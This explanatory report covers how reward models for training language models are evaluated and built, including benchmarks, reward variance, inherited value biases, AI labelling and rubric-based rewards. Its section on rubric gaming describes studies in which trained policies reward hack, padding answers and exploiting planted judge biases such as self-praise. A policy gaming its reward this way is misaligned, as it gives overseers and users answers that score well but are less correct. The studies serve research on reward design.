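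Nobody has measured p for a real reward model, and the values in the table are only examples. p probably varies with the quality being judged. If people value completeness in the same way on every subject, a comparison of two algebra answers also helps with tax questions, and p is close to 1 for completeness. But comparisons of algebra answers contain almost no information about whether a tax answer applies the right rule.

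## Does a reward model stay accurate on tasks it was not trained on?

If a comparison of two algebra answers contains almost no information about tax law, a reward model that has to judge answers on both subjects needs either far more data or a way to generalise from what it has learned. Three kinds of change can make a reward model less accurate. The task can be new, as when a model trained on everyday chat has to judge research reports. The style can be new, as when an answer presents the same facts in a longer or plainer form. The answers can also come from a different policy than the one whose answers annotators judged, even if it is only a later version of that policy.

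Researchers test a reward model on new tasks by measuring its accuracy separately in each domain, preferably on unpublished prompts. They test whether style affects its judgments by rewriting the same right and wrong answers in several formats and checking whether the ranking changes. They test the effect of a change of policy by sampling answers from the new policy, having people or a gold model compare them, and measuring how far the reward model's accuracy drops below its usual level.

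### New tasks

Malik and colleagues made RewardBench 2 harder than RewardBench, the 2024 test that most developers were using. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and about 70% of them are previously unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. In five domains, the reward model scores four answers, only one of which is right, so random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does well on Ties if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones.

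Reward models score about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench, but part of the drop comes from the format. RewardBench 2 compares each correct answer with three wrong ones instead of one. An earlier 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork AI scored 93.1% on the first benchmark and 71.8% on the second. If it had a 93.1% chance of beating each wrong answer and its mistakes were independent, it would beat all three 0.931³, or 81%, of the time. The format could therefore account for roughly 12 of the 21 points.

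The best-performing model in the paper was the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, the series trained on 26 million cleaned pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model from 2025 that the researchers prompted to act as a judge, had different strengths.

| Domain | What earns a high score | Skywork-Reward-V2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | Preferring the answer to the question asked | 98.4% | 80.5% |
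| Safety | Complying or refusing as appropriate | 96.7% | 88.1% |
| Factuality | Detecting false statements | 84.6% | 75.5% |
| Ties | Separating all right answers from all wrong ones | 81.2% | 81.1% |
| Maths | Finding the correct solution | 77.6% | 89.8% |
| Precise instructions | Checking rules such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3% | 61.9% |
| Average | | 84.1% | 79.5% |

The 32-point spread in the Skywork column partly reflects how hard the items are. For Focus, language models wrote the wrong answers in response to a slightly altered question, so those answers are fairly easy to spot. But difficulty alone can't explain why Gemini scored 12 points higher than Skywork on maths and 18 points lower on Focus. A reward model can therefore average 84% and still be a poor guide in one domain.

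The Skywork model was still the best scalar reward model in a comparison that *Skill-RM* (2026) published in June. Its closest listed rival on RewardBench 2 was a 32-billion-parameter language model that judged answers against written criteria and scored 82.3%. In February, *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had reported the best RewardBench 2 results up to then for another judge that works from written principles.

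RewardBench 2 mostly measures accuracy on new prompts for familiar tasks, and results can be very different on a task that such benchmarks leave out. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested the same Skywork model on judging how a chatbot uses what it remembers about a person. Each of 291 comparisons paired an answer that drew on the person's stored memories with one that didn't. The reward model saw the memories and agreed with people 52.9% of the time, less than the 55.0% it would have reached by always choosing the answer without memories. It chose the answer that used the memories in 81.1% of comparisons, while people chose it in 45.0%. When the researchers removed the memories from its input, it chose that answer only 19.6% of the time. The model seems to have treated any use of the supplied memories as a sign of relevance, whereas people often found it unnecessary or unwelcome.

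Judging agents that act over many steps is a bigger change of task. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (November 2026) tests reward models on the long reports that AI research agents write, and Malik and colleagues list separate benchmarks for web agents and for systems that retrieve documents. The six domains in their own benchmark, RewardBench 2, cover only written answers. An agent that edits a company's code may take hundreds of actions, and its final message may not mention a careless one. A high score on RewardBench 2 is therefore very little evidence about how well a reward model would judge agents.

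### The same content in another style

Style and quality often go together in training data, so a test has to separate them. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to write both the right and the wrong answer to each prompt, except for harmful answers, which a less restricted model wrote. The two answers could differ by a single word. In one example, the correct answer explained that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one was identical but said "entanglement". A reward model gave the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, but it gave a longer version of the wrong answer 4.66.

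RM-Bench has three versions of every answer: a short one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with headings and lists. Pairing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine combinations. Both answers have the same style in the three "normal" combinations. The right answer is more elaborate than the wrong one in the three "easy" combinations and less elaborate in the three "hard" ones.

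The leading model of 2024, another 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Skywork AI, was 89.0% accurate on easy pairs, 74.7% on normal pairs and 46.6% on hard ones. On hard pairs in maths and code it was right only about 30% of the time, far worse than guessing. Hard accuracy on its own can mislead because a reward model that always chose the plainer answer would score 100% on hard pairs and 0% on easy ones. One model in the study, SOLAR-10.7B, leaned towards plainer answers, scoring 57.5% on easy pairs and 69.4% on hard ones.

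These results are now badly out of date. *Patterning in Practice* (September 2026) lists the experimental version of Skywork-Reward-V2 at 97.6% on easy pairs, 96.9% on normal pairs and 93.5% on hard ones. This model is no larger than the 2024 leader and was built from the same Llama model, so the improvement came from the training data. The starting model also matters, since the Qwen3 version of the same size reached only 70.1% on hard pairs. RM-Bench takes its prompts from public tests, and a model trained on tens of millions of public pairs may have seen some of them. Even so, a reward model can learn to resist the effects of length and formatting, the two kinds of style that RM-Bench varies. It may still respond to others, such as confidence or flattery.

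### Answers from another policy

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the cleanest measurement of what happens when the policy changes. The researchers trained five reward models for one policy, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and used a larger reward model as the gold standard. They varied how many of the training pairs contained Pythia's own answers. The remaining pairs came from UltraFeedback, with answers from other models.

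A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback pairs was 76.2% accurate on answers of that kind but 58.7% accurate on Pythia's answers. Training only on Pythia's answers raised accuracy on them to 66.0%, so unfamiliar answers account for about 7 points of the 17.5-point gap. Much of the rest probably arises because two answers from the same policy are harder to tell apart. Training only on Pythia's answers also lowered accuracy on UltraFeedback to 63.0%. An even mixture of the two avoided most of both losses, with 75.8% on UltraFeedback and 64.0% on Pythia's answers.

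For training, a reward model needs to be accurate on the policy's own answers. Public benchmarks can't measure this accuracy because they don't contain those answers.

### Does benchmark accuracy predict usefulness?

A reward model's accuracy carries over to best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to questions from seven tests of maths, coding, knowledge and other skills. The correlation between a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of its choices was 0.87. The answers came from an early version of Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers picked this fairly weak model because stronger ones got so many of the 16 answers right that the reward model's choice made little difference. The correlation may well be lower for answers from a leading model.

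Reinforcement learning gave a different result. The researchers used 17 reward models to train the same early version of Tulu, which had averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training.

| Reward models | Score on RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 built on Tulu, trained on matching prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| 3 built on Tulu, deliberately made poor | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
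| 2 built on Tulu, trained on other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| 3 built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Reward models with very low benchmark scores produced poor policies. But among the nine reward models in the top row, a 19-point gap in benchmark score had no visible effect on the policy. The three Llama models had the highest benchmark scores and were best at choosing among 16 answers, yet they barely improved the policy. The one that scored 72.9 on the benchmark produced a policy that scored 54.5, while a Tulu model that scored 49.8 produced one that scored 60.2.

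The gap is surprising because Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct start from the same pre-trained Llama model and differ only in their later training. It remained when Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with a weaker KL penalty. They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to a model from their own policy's lineage, instead of downloading the finished reward model. That seems sensible, although the evidence is three reward models and one policy, and nobody has established what causes the gap. One possible cause is that reward models slightly favour the writing of the model they started from, a preference the researchers found on a separate set of 977 prompts. A Llama reward model might therefore push a Tulu policy towards Llama's habits instead of towards better answers.

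Other benchmarks have the same weakness. RM-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the performance of trained policies, which Liu, Yao and colleagues describe as strong, but it came from only four reward models and was not statistically significant. The correlation for the first RewardBench was 0.21. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), two scorers for image-and-text models were almost equally accurate on one benchmark, at 59.7% and 60.3%. On a second benchmark, one was 6 points better at catching hallucinations and the other was 7 points better at judging reasoning. They also differed when selecting answers, and how much a scorer helped depended on the answers it had to choose from.

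Benchmarks also become less informative as developers compete on them. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared 31 leading open reward models and found that an increase from about 80% to above 90% on the first RewardBench did not reliably bring better results on seven newer tests. Of the top 20 models, 16 shared a starting model or had very similar training data. But across the 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained themselves, scores on the two versions of RewardBench had a correlation of 0.97. The first version was probably still informative, but only for models that nobody had tuned to it. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) makes a similar case about social bias, using five models that include two former RewardBench leaders.

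### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Razin and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the weak link between a reward model's accuracy and the results of reinforcement learning. Accuracy depends only on the order of the model's scores, while training also depends on how far apart they are.

Suppose a policy gives three answers with equal probability. One reward model ranks them perfectly but gives them almost the same score. A second puts the two poorer answers in the wrong order, so it ranks only two of the three pairs correctly. But it scores the best answer far above the rest.

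| Answer | True quality | Accurate model's score | Less accurate model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1.0 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| Middling | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| Worst | 0.0 | 0.48 | 0.1 |

A policy sets the probability of each answer through a number called a logit, and a higher logit makes the answer more likely. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, one update changes the logit by

step size × probability of the answer × (its score − average score)

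With a step size of 1, the accurate model raises the best answer's logit by 1/3 × 0.02, or 0.007. That answer's probability rises from 33.3% to 33.6%, and the policy's average quality from 0.500 to 0.502. The less accurate model scores the best answer 0.63 above its average score of 0.37, so it raises the same logit by 1/3 × 0.63, or 0.21. The probability rises to 40.7% and average quality to 0.553. One update with the less accurate model improves average quality by about 24 times as much.

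Reward variance is half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers drawn from the policy. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as 1 divided by the cube root of this variance. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller and the other factors in the bound stay the same, the minimum training time is 10 times as long.

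In the example, a developer could multiply the accurate model's scores by 25. Real reward models are harder to fix because their scores may be widely spread overall but bunched on the answers a particular policy writes. The researchers therefore put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Some training algorithms also divide the scores for each prompt by their spread, which corrects for bunching but magnifies small errors along with small real differences.

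The size of the gap between scores doesn't affect best-of-n sampling, which takes the highest-scoring answer whether it leads by 0.02 or by 2. A perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for this method, which helps explain why benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-n results so much better.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues added a sixth reward model, made by squeezing the gold model's scores together without changing their order. It was 100% accurate but had a variance of only 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the other five. Pythia improved much more slowly with it than with less accurate models. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's own answers, and 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy. The negative correlation is largely due to the squeezed model,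 which the researchers designed to be accurate but to improve Pythia slowly, and six reward models are a small sample.

In the first couple of passes, training on some of the imperfect reward models raised the gold reward more than training on it directly. But with longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and sometimes fell. In a second experiment, with four public reward models, high variance didn't help without accuracy. The model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score but not in the gold reward. Which of the four worked best depended on the policy, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

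### One general model or several specialised ones

A developer could train a separate reward model for each domain and send each prompt to the appropriate one. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much accuracy a general model loses by being trained on all the domains together.

Some learning clearly carries over between subjects, as the forum-trained models showed when votes on mathematics questions helped them predict chatbot users' choices. Malik and colleagues provide a way to estimate the cost of combining data. They trained reward models on Tulu's 270,000 pairs, on 80,000 pairs from Skywork AI, and on both. These are the best results with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the starting model:

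| Domain | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 75.4% | 62.5% | 74.3% |
| Precise instructions | 45.0% | 38.1% | 44.4% |
| Maths | 63.9% | 66.7% | 61.7% |
| Safety | 86.7% | 92.0% | 89.6% |
| Focus | 76.2% | 92.3% | 90.7% |
| Ties | 69.1% | 71.1% | 76.4% |
| Average | 69.4% | 70.5% | 72.8% |

There is some interference, since the combined model was slightly worse than the better of the other two in every domain except Ties. But a perfect router, which sent each domain to whichever of the two separate models was better at it, would average 73.8%, only one point above the combined model. With the four other starting models of similar size, the router would be 0.7 points ahead in one case and behind in three, by as much as 6 points with Qwen 2.5. On this evidence, a general reward model loses very little accuracy. Both datasets are broad mixtures, however, so the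 comparison is weaker evidence about a model trained only on, for example, medical questions.

The starting model can matter more than the preference data. Reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, which is strong at maths, reached 71.6% in maths, compared with 69.9% for one built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama. A team that cares mainly about one subject might gain more from choosing a good starting model than from collecting comparisons in that subject.

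Helpfulness and harmlessness are the usual example of goals that interfere with each other. Refusing is right for some prompts and wrong for others, and Anthropic's early assistant became evasive because its harmlessness data contained few thoughtful replies. But a reward model takes the prompt as input, so it can learn when each goal applies. RM-Bench includes both dangerous requests and harmless ones that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, and the leading model in 2024 was already 95.7% accurate on the two together. High safety scores on RewardBench 2 slightly overstate how well models handle such prompts, because Malik and colleagues left out categories where people disagree about what a model should do. Training on either goal would not settle those disagreements.

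Multi-objective reward models give each goal its own score, and developers can then weight the scores. NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, for instance, scores correctness and verbosity separately. When Liu, Yao and colleagues plotted these two scores for RM-Bench answers, right and wrong answers had clearly different correctness scores only in the safety domain. In maths and code the correctness scores overlapped heavily, so scoring correctness separately did not reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

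ArmoRM uses a small additional network to choose the weights on its separate scores for each prompt, in effect routing between goals inside one model. In the results that Liu, Zeng and colleagues collected, it scored 66.5% on RewardBench 2, against 71.8% for an ordinary Skywork model of the same size, but did better on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, with 55.8% against 49.3%. The two models' training data differed, so this isn't a fair test of the design, but it suggests that separate scores help more with style than with general accuracy. The ordinary Bradley–Terry models in the newer Skywork series have since overtaken both.

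### Values inherited from the starting model

A reward model still scores answers to questions that its preference data don't cover, and part of that score comes from the language model it started as. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied this with questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The researchers had each of ten leading reward models score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. They then looked at two groups of words that psychologists use, agency words about individual goals (such as "success" and "skills") and communion words about relationships (such as "love" and "friends").

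Across 27 questions of this kind, reward models built on Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher than models built on Google's Gemma did, while the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing ever. The difference was moderate, and the Llama models also scored communion words highly. Their ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, compared with 5 and none for the Gemma models. One developer had trained a Llama and a Gemma reward model on the same preference data, and their top answers were variants of "Freedom" and "Love", respectively.

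The researchers found the same difference in the language models before any reward training. They used the algebra behind DPO to treat the change from one language model to another as if a reward had caused it. The implied reward for a word is proportional to log(q/p), where p is the probability Gemma gives the word and q is the probability Llama gives it. Because very unlikely words can produce huge values, they multiplied log(q/p) by the average of p and q. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

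Preference data reduce these differences slowly. Christian and colleagues trained small Llama and Gemma reward models on identical data with identical settings. With 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. They came close together on these words only with roughly 100,000 pairs, and reward models built on Qwen still differed from both at that point. Another pair of models had a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training method was designed to preserve the language model's original abilities and may have preserved its values as well.

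The study used one-word answers, which are much shorter than the paragraphs reward models usually score, and it did not train policies to measure how much of the difference they would learn. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in longer answers. The results also raise a problem with the advice to build the reward model from the same model family as the policy. A policy and a reward model derived from the same base model are likely to share its biases, and the KL penalty keeps the policy close to where it started. Only the preference data would then correct an unwanted bias, and only if annotators happened to compare answers that revealed it.

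## What is gained and lost when AI judges, written criteria or automatic checks replace human comparisons?

Human comparisons are slow to collect and do not record why an annotator preferred one answer to another. Developers now get much of their reward from other sources. An AI model can label pairs according to written principles, or a reward model can write out its judgement before giving a score. Developers can also write a rubric listing what a good answer needs, or check answers automatically, for example with unit tests. People still make decisions under each method, but fewer of them, and usually before training starts.

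### Labels from written principles

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained an assistant to avoid harm without any human labels of which answers were harmful. Instead, the researchers wrote a list of about ten principles, which they called a constitution.

The method starts with an assistant trained only to be helpful, using human feedback. The researchers gave it prompts that crowdworkers had written to provoke harmful answers. After each answer, they asked the assistant to criticise its response using a randomly chosen principle, then revise it. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the assistant recommends an app. The assistant then notes in its critique that this would invade the neighbour's privacy, and advises against it in its revision. After several such rounds, the researchers fine-tuned a language model on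 the final revisions.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. An AI model then chose between them in a multiple-choice question that quoted one of the principles. The researchers mixed these choices with human comparisons of helpfulness, trained an ordinary reward model on the mixture and used it for reinforcement learning. Human input on harm shrank from tens of thousands of labels to the principles and a few worked examples, but people still supplied all the labels on helpfulness.

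Crowdworkers found the new assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels of harm, at the same level of helpfulness. The comparison was slightly unfair to the older assistant, because its annotators had rewarded evasive replies, whereas the researchers told these crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. But this also shows the method's main practical advantage, which is that Anthropic could change the training target by rewriting a few sentences, without a new round of labelling.

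Google researchers compared AI and human labels more directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. A language model read two answers, reasoned about them and estimated the probability that each was better. Because the order of the answers affected its choice, the researchers asked again with the order reversed and averaged the results. They then trained one reward model on the AI's labels and another on human labels, and people judged the policies trained with each.

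| Source of reward | Preferred to starting policy, summaries | Preferred to starting policy, helpful dialogue | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 64% |
| Reward model, human labels | 73% | 64% | 76% |
| Reward model, AI labels | 71% | 63% | 88% |
| Direct AI scores | 74% | 66% | – |

For the last row, the researchers replaced the reward model with a small language model that rated each answer from 1 to 10 during training. The score was the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. If it gave 20% to a rating of 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8, the score would be 7.1. This avoids the problem of a reward model going out of date as the policy changes. Combining human and AI labels brought no improvement over human labels alone.

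These are good results for scalability, but they date from 2023 and cover fairly simple tasks. AI labels have done less well on harder tasks. When Skywork AI cleaned its pool of public comparisons, AI labelling alone improved the reward model much less than human-guided labelling did. AI labelling can also repeat a mistake more consistently than human labelling does. If forty annotators interpret "harmful" in slightly different ways, some of their errors cancel out, whereas a single model applies the same interpretation to every pair.

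### Reward models that write before they score

A generative reward model can judge the same answer differently each time, so developers can improve its accuracy by running it repeatedly and combining the results. Repetition doesn't help a scalar reward model, which always gives the same answer the same score.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from DeepSeek and Tsinghua University, develops this idea. Its 27-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-GRM, first writes judging principles for the question at hand, then criticises the answers and scores each from 1 to 10.

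Its training still depends on preference data. The researchers sampled several judgements of each comparison and kept those that gave the preferred answer the highest score. They dropped comparisons that the model always got right, because these were too easy to teach it anything. After fine-tuning on the remaining judgements, they used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when the preferred answer received the highest score and −1 otherwise.

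Judgements are combined by adding up their scores. If three judgements give two answers 7 and 6, 6 and 7, and 8 and 6, the totals are 21 and 19, so the first answer wins even though it scored lower in one of them. Totals also make finer distinctions than a single mark out of 10. A scalar model, called the meta reward model, estimates which judgements are sound, and only the half it rates higher are counted.

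| Reward model | RewardBench | Human preference (PPE) | Correctness (PPE) | RMB | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model, comparable data | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 1 judgement | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| 32 judgements | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| Best 16 of 32 | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

The generative model did better overall because it scored higher on RewardBench and RMB. But the scalar model was ahead on both PPE tests, which cover human preference and questions with a verifiable answer, even when the generative model used 32 judgements. The quality of the principles also mattered. Principles that GPT-4o wrote for itself did not improve its accuracy on difficult chat comparisons (75.9%, against 76.1% without them). Accuracy rose to 77.8% when the researchers kept only principles that had led to the right verdict, but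 selecting them required comparisons with known answers.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that generative reward models are usually more accurate than scalar ones, but take more computing power to run and are harder to train. But greater accuracy may not produce a better policy. In Raychev, Lile and Rafailov's experiments with short stories, policies trained with reasoning judges usually peaked lower.

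### PaTaRM and the appetite for data

Many generative reward models can only compare answers, which is awkward for reinforcement learning. Ranking N answers takes on the order of N log N comparisons, and the developer then has to turn the results into a score for each answer. A model that grades one answer at a time avoids this, but normally has to learn from human grades, which are expensive and inconsistent. *PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) trains such a model on ordinary preference pairs instead.

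One reward model grades the two answers in a pair separately, several times each, using fixed criteria for the type of task and others that it writes for the request. During training, it earns a reward for grading the preferred answer only if that grade is above the rejected answer's average grade, and for grading the rejected answer only if that grade is below the preferred answer's average.

Suppose the preferred answer gets grades of 8, 6, 9 and 7, and the rejected one gets 5, 7, 6 and 6, which average 6. The preferred answer's 6 earns no reward, its 7 and 8 earn 1.2 each, and its 9 earns 1.4 because it is more than 2 points above that average. When every positive margin earned the same reward, the 8-billion-parameter model collapsed late in training.

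Jian and colleagues also trained a scalar model on the same data, about 39,000 pairs, from the same starting model, Qwen3-8B.

| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no reward training | 78.1% | 71.0% | 62.8% |
| Scalar model | 86.3% | 70.3% | 56.2% |
| PaTaRM | 84.3% | 78.7% | 74.7% |

The scalar model was slightly better than PaTaRM on RewardBench but much worse on the hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. PaTaRM was also better at choosing among eight answers from a small model, but the 8-billion-parameter versions of the two performed almost equally on answers from the stronger GPT-4o-mini.

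Jian and colleagues conclude that scalar models are "highly data-hungry". Their evidence is that an earlier Skywork model, trained on a larger dataset, scored 92.5% on RewardBench, about 6 points more than their own scalar model. This is weak evidence because they did not vary the amount of data, and the Skywork model was built on Llama. In Skywork AI's later series, models built on Llama also did better than those built on Qwen3.

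That later series, trained on 26 million pairs, is a better test. Its scalar version built on Qwen3-8B was right on 70.1% of RM-Bench's hard pairs. It scored 14 points higher than Jian and colleagues' scalar model after training on more than 600 times as many pairs, but still scored below PaTaRM. This comparison supports their claim, but Skywork's experimental Llama model, also scalar, reached 93.5%. Written judgements therefore seem to make better use of a small dataset, while a scalar model with a suitable starting point and millions of clean pairs can score well above PaTaRM.

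PaTaRM was also more robust to wrong labels. When the researchers flipped half of the labels at random, the scalar model's accuracy fell to chance, while PaTaRM's dropped at first and then recovered. But with half of them flipped, the labels contain no information about anyone's preferences, so PaTaRM's remaining accuracy must come from what it had learned before. A reward model that is robust to bad labels may also be slow to learn from good ones that contradict what it has already learned.

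### Unstable verdicts

AI judges can change their verdicts even when the input stays the same. *OSReward* (2026), a test of judges for agents that operate computers, found that 6% to 9% of verdicts flipped when the judge saw the same input again. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), 21.2% of outcomes on individual prompts changed between identical runs. That study used two models of nearly equal quality, so its figure is probably high. The overall result moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points, but reinforcement learning uses the individual scores. Rephrasing a request can also change the verdict, as it usually did for the large judge in RMGAP.

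Some developers avoid AI judges. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), on training models for peer review, excludes them from both the reward and the evaluation. Others first measure the noise in a judge's scores. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's report on its own models, describes a test that compares how much scores vary across different answers to the same prompt with how much they vary when the judge rescores the same answer.

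Averaging repeated judgements reduces this noise. If the noise has half the variance of the real differences in quality, as in the earlier example of regressional error, two-thirds of a gain in score is real. Averaging four independent judgements raises that share to 89%. Averaging does not remove errors that all the judgements share, as with ensembles of reward models. In *OSReward*, the top three judges tended to fail on the same cases, so their majority vote was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone, at several times the cost.

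### How a rubric becomes a score

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave an AI judge a separate list of criteria for each prompt. The judge decides whether the answer meets each one, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight:

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.9 for criteria about avoiding a common mistake, 0.7 for important criteria and 0.3 for optional ones.

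One sample prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends about 150 over the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. Suppose answer A shows the calculation and recommends the full 780, while answer B recommends 150 and explains why but doesn't show the calculation.

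| Criterion (shortened) | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the safer dose | 0.7 | First half only | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
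| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| Notes that the acidosis is severe and needs caution | 0.3 | Yes | No |

The weights add up to 5.3. Answer B scores 2.6/5.3, or 0.49. A strict judge gives answer A 2.0/5.3, or 0.38. But if the judge accepts the fourth criterion as met when only half of it is, answer A scores 2.7/5.3, or 0.51, and training favours the answer with the risky dose.

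Combining the criteria differently would prevent this. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes systems that give no reward unless an answer meets every criterion, and notes that safety typically has to override the other criteria. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score, so that the judge decided how to weigh the criteria.

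They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy this way. Compared with a judge that rated answers from 1 to 10, rubrics improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded by criteria that doctors wrote, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Most of the HealthBench gain may have come from extra information, because the AI model that wrote the rubrics was given a good reference answer and the simple judge was not. In a smaller HealthBench experiment, the simple judge's policy scored 23.9%. Giving the judge the reference answer raised this to 31.7%, and turning that answer into a rubric raised it to 35.9%. Rubrics written without a reference answer reached 32.0%.

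Rubrics written by people did no better, at 34.8%. People could therefore supply a good answer to each question instead of a list of criteria, which helps the method scale. But one generic rubric for all prompts worked worse than a separate rubric for each, so a developer covering many tasks needs many rubrics.

### How policies game rubrics

Three of the same researchers also worked on *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a later study of what can go wrong. The researchers trained policies on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, and had a panel of three leading models from different companies check the results. At regular intervals, they measured how much of the training judge's credit for newly met criteria was rejected by all three panel members.

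With the weak judge, the rejected share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge it stayed between 15% and 28%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They gave credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, as in the bicarbonate example, that only implied the required point, or that made a related point instead.

A better judge reduces these errors, but it can't correct a rubric that leaves something out. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the policy trained with the strong judge to the original on 85.8% of medical prompts, but without them it preferred the original on 78.4%. On a 7-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

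The likely reason is that 90% of the weight in these rubrics was for things an answer should contain, and less than 9% was for errors or things to avoid. A policy can satisfy such a rubric by adding more content, and it's much easier to list the facts an answer needs than all the ways it could mislead. HealthBench is less imbalanced, with 76% of its weight on content, but the gains in *Rubrics as Rewards* may still overstate how much the answers improved. However, Mahmoud and colleagues' study used only AI evaluators and a single training run per configuration, and it did not test whether rebalancing the rubrics would solve the problem.

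Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in a judge's scores to see when a policy found them. They added 0.5 to the score whenever an answer contained certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. This bonus is large, since they counted an answer as successful if its ordinary score was above 0.5. The policy exploited the bias in six of eight settings. With a bonus for self-praise, it scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 after training without the bonus and 42.8 before any training.

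Policies found a bias sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers early in training. Reward models learn to favour length for much the same reason. This overlap also makes the biases most likely to do damage hard to notice at first, because the answers that show them are often good.

Developers can revise a rubric during training as the model learns new ways to exploit it, much as they collect fresh comparisons in ordinary RLHF. According to *Seeing the Forest and the Trees*, revising the rubric handles a changing policy better than keeping it fixed, but it adds cost and can make training less stable.

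### Rewards that a program can check

The simplest rubric has a single criterion that a program can check. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the policy's final answer with the known one and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, it runs unit tests.

Such verifiable rewards scale well because each check costs almost nothing and the checker stays equally accurate as the policy improves or its style changes. People supply the problems and the answers or tests, which training can reuse as often as needed. Oakland University's lecture slides *Reward Signals* rate verifiable rewards as exact, unlimited in scale and nearly free, but narrow.

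Liu, Xu and colleagues note that automatic checks need problems whose answers are already known or easy to obtain. Most checks also give only a pass or fail at the end, which gives the policy little information about where its reasoning went wrong. A check covers only what its author could specify. For example, a unit test can confirm that a function sorts a list, but not that another programmer could maintain it.

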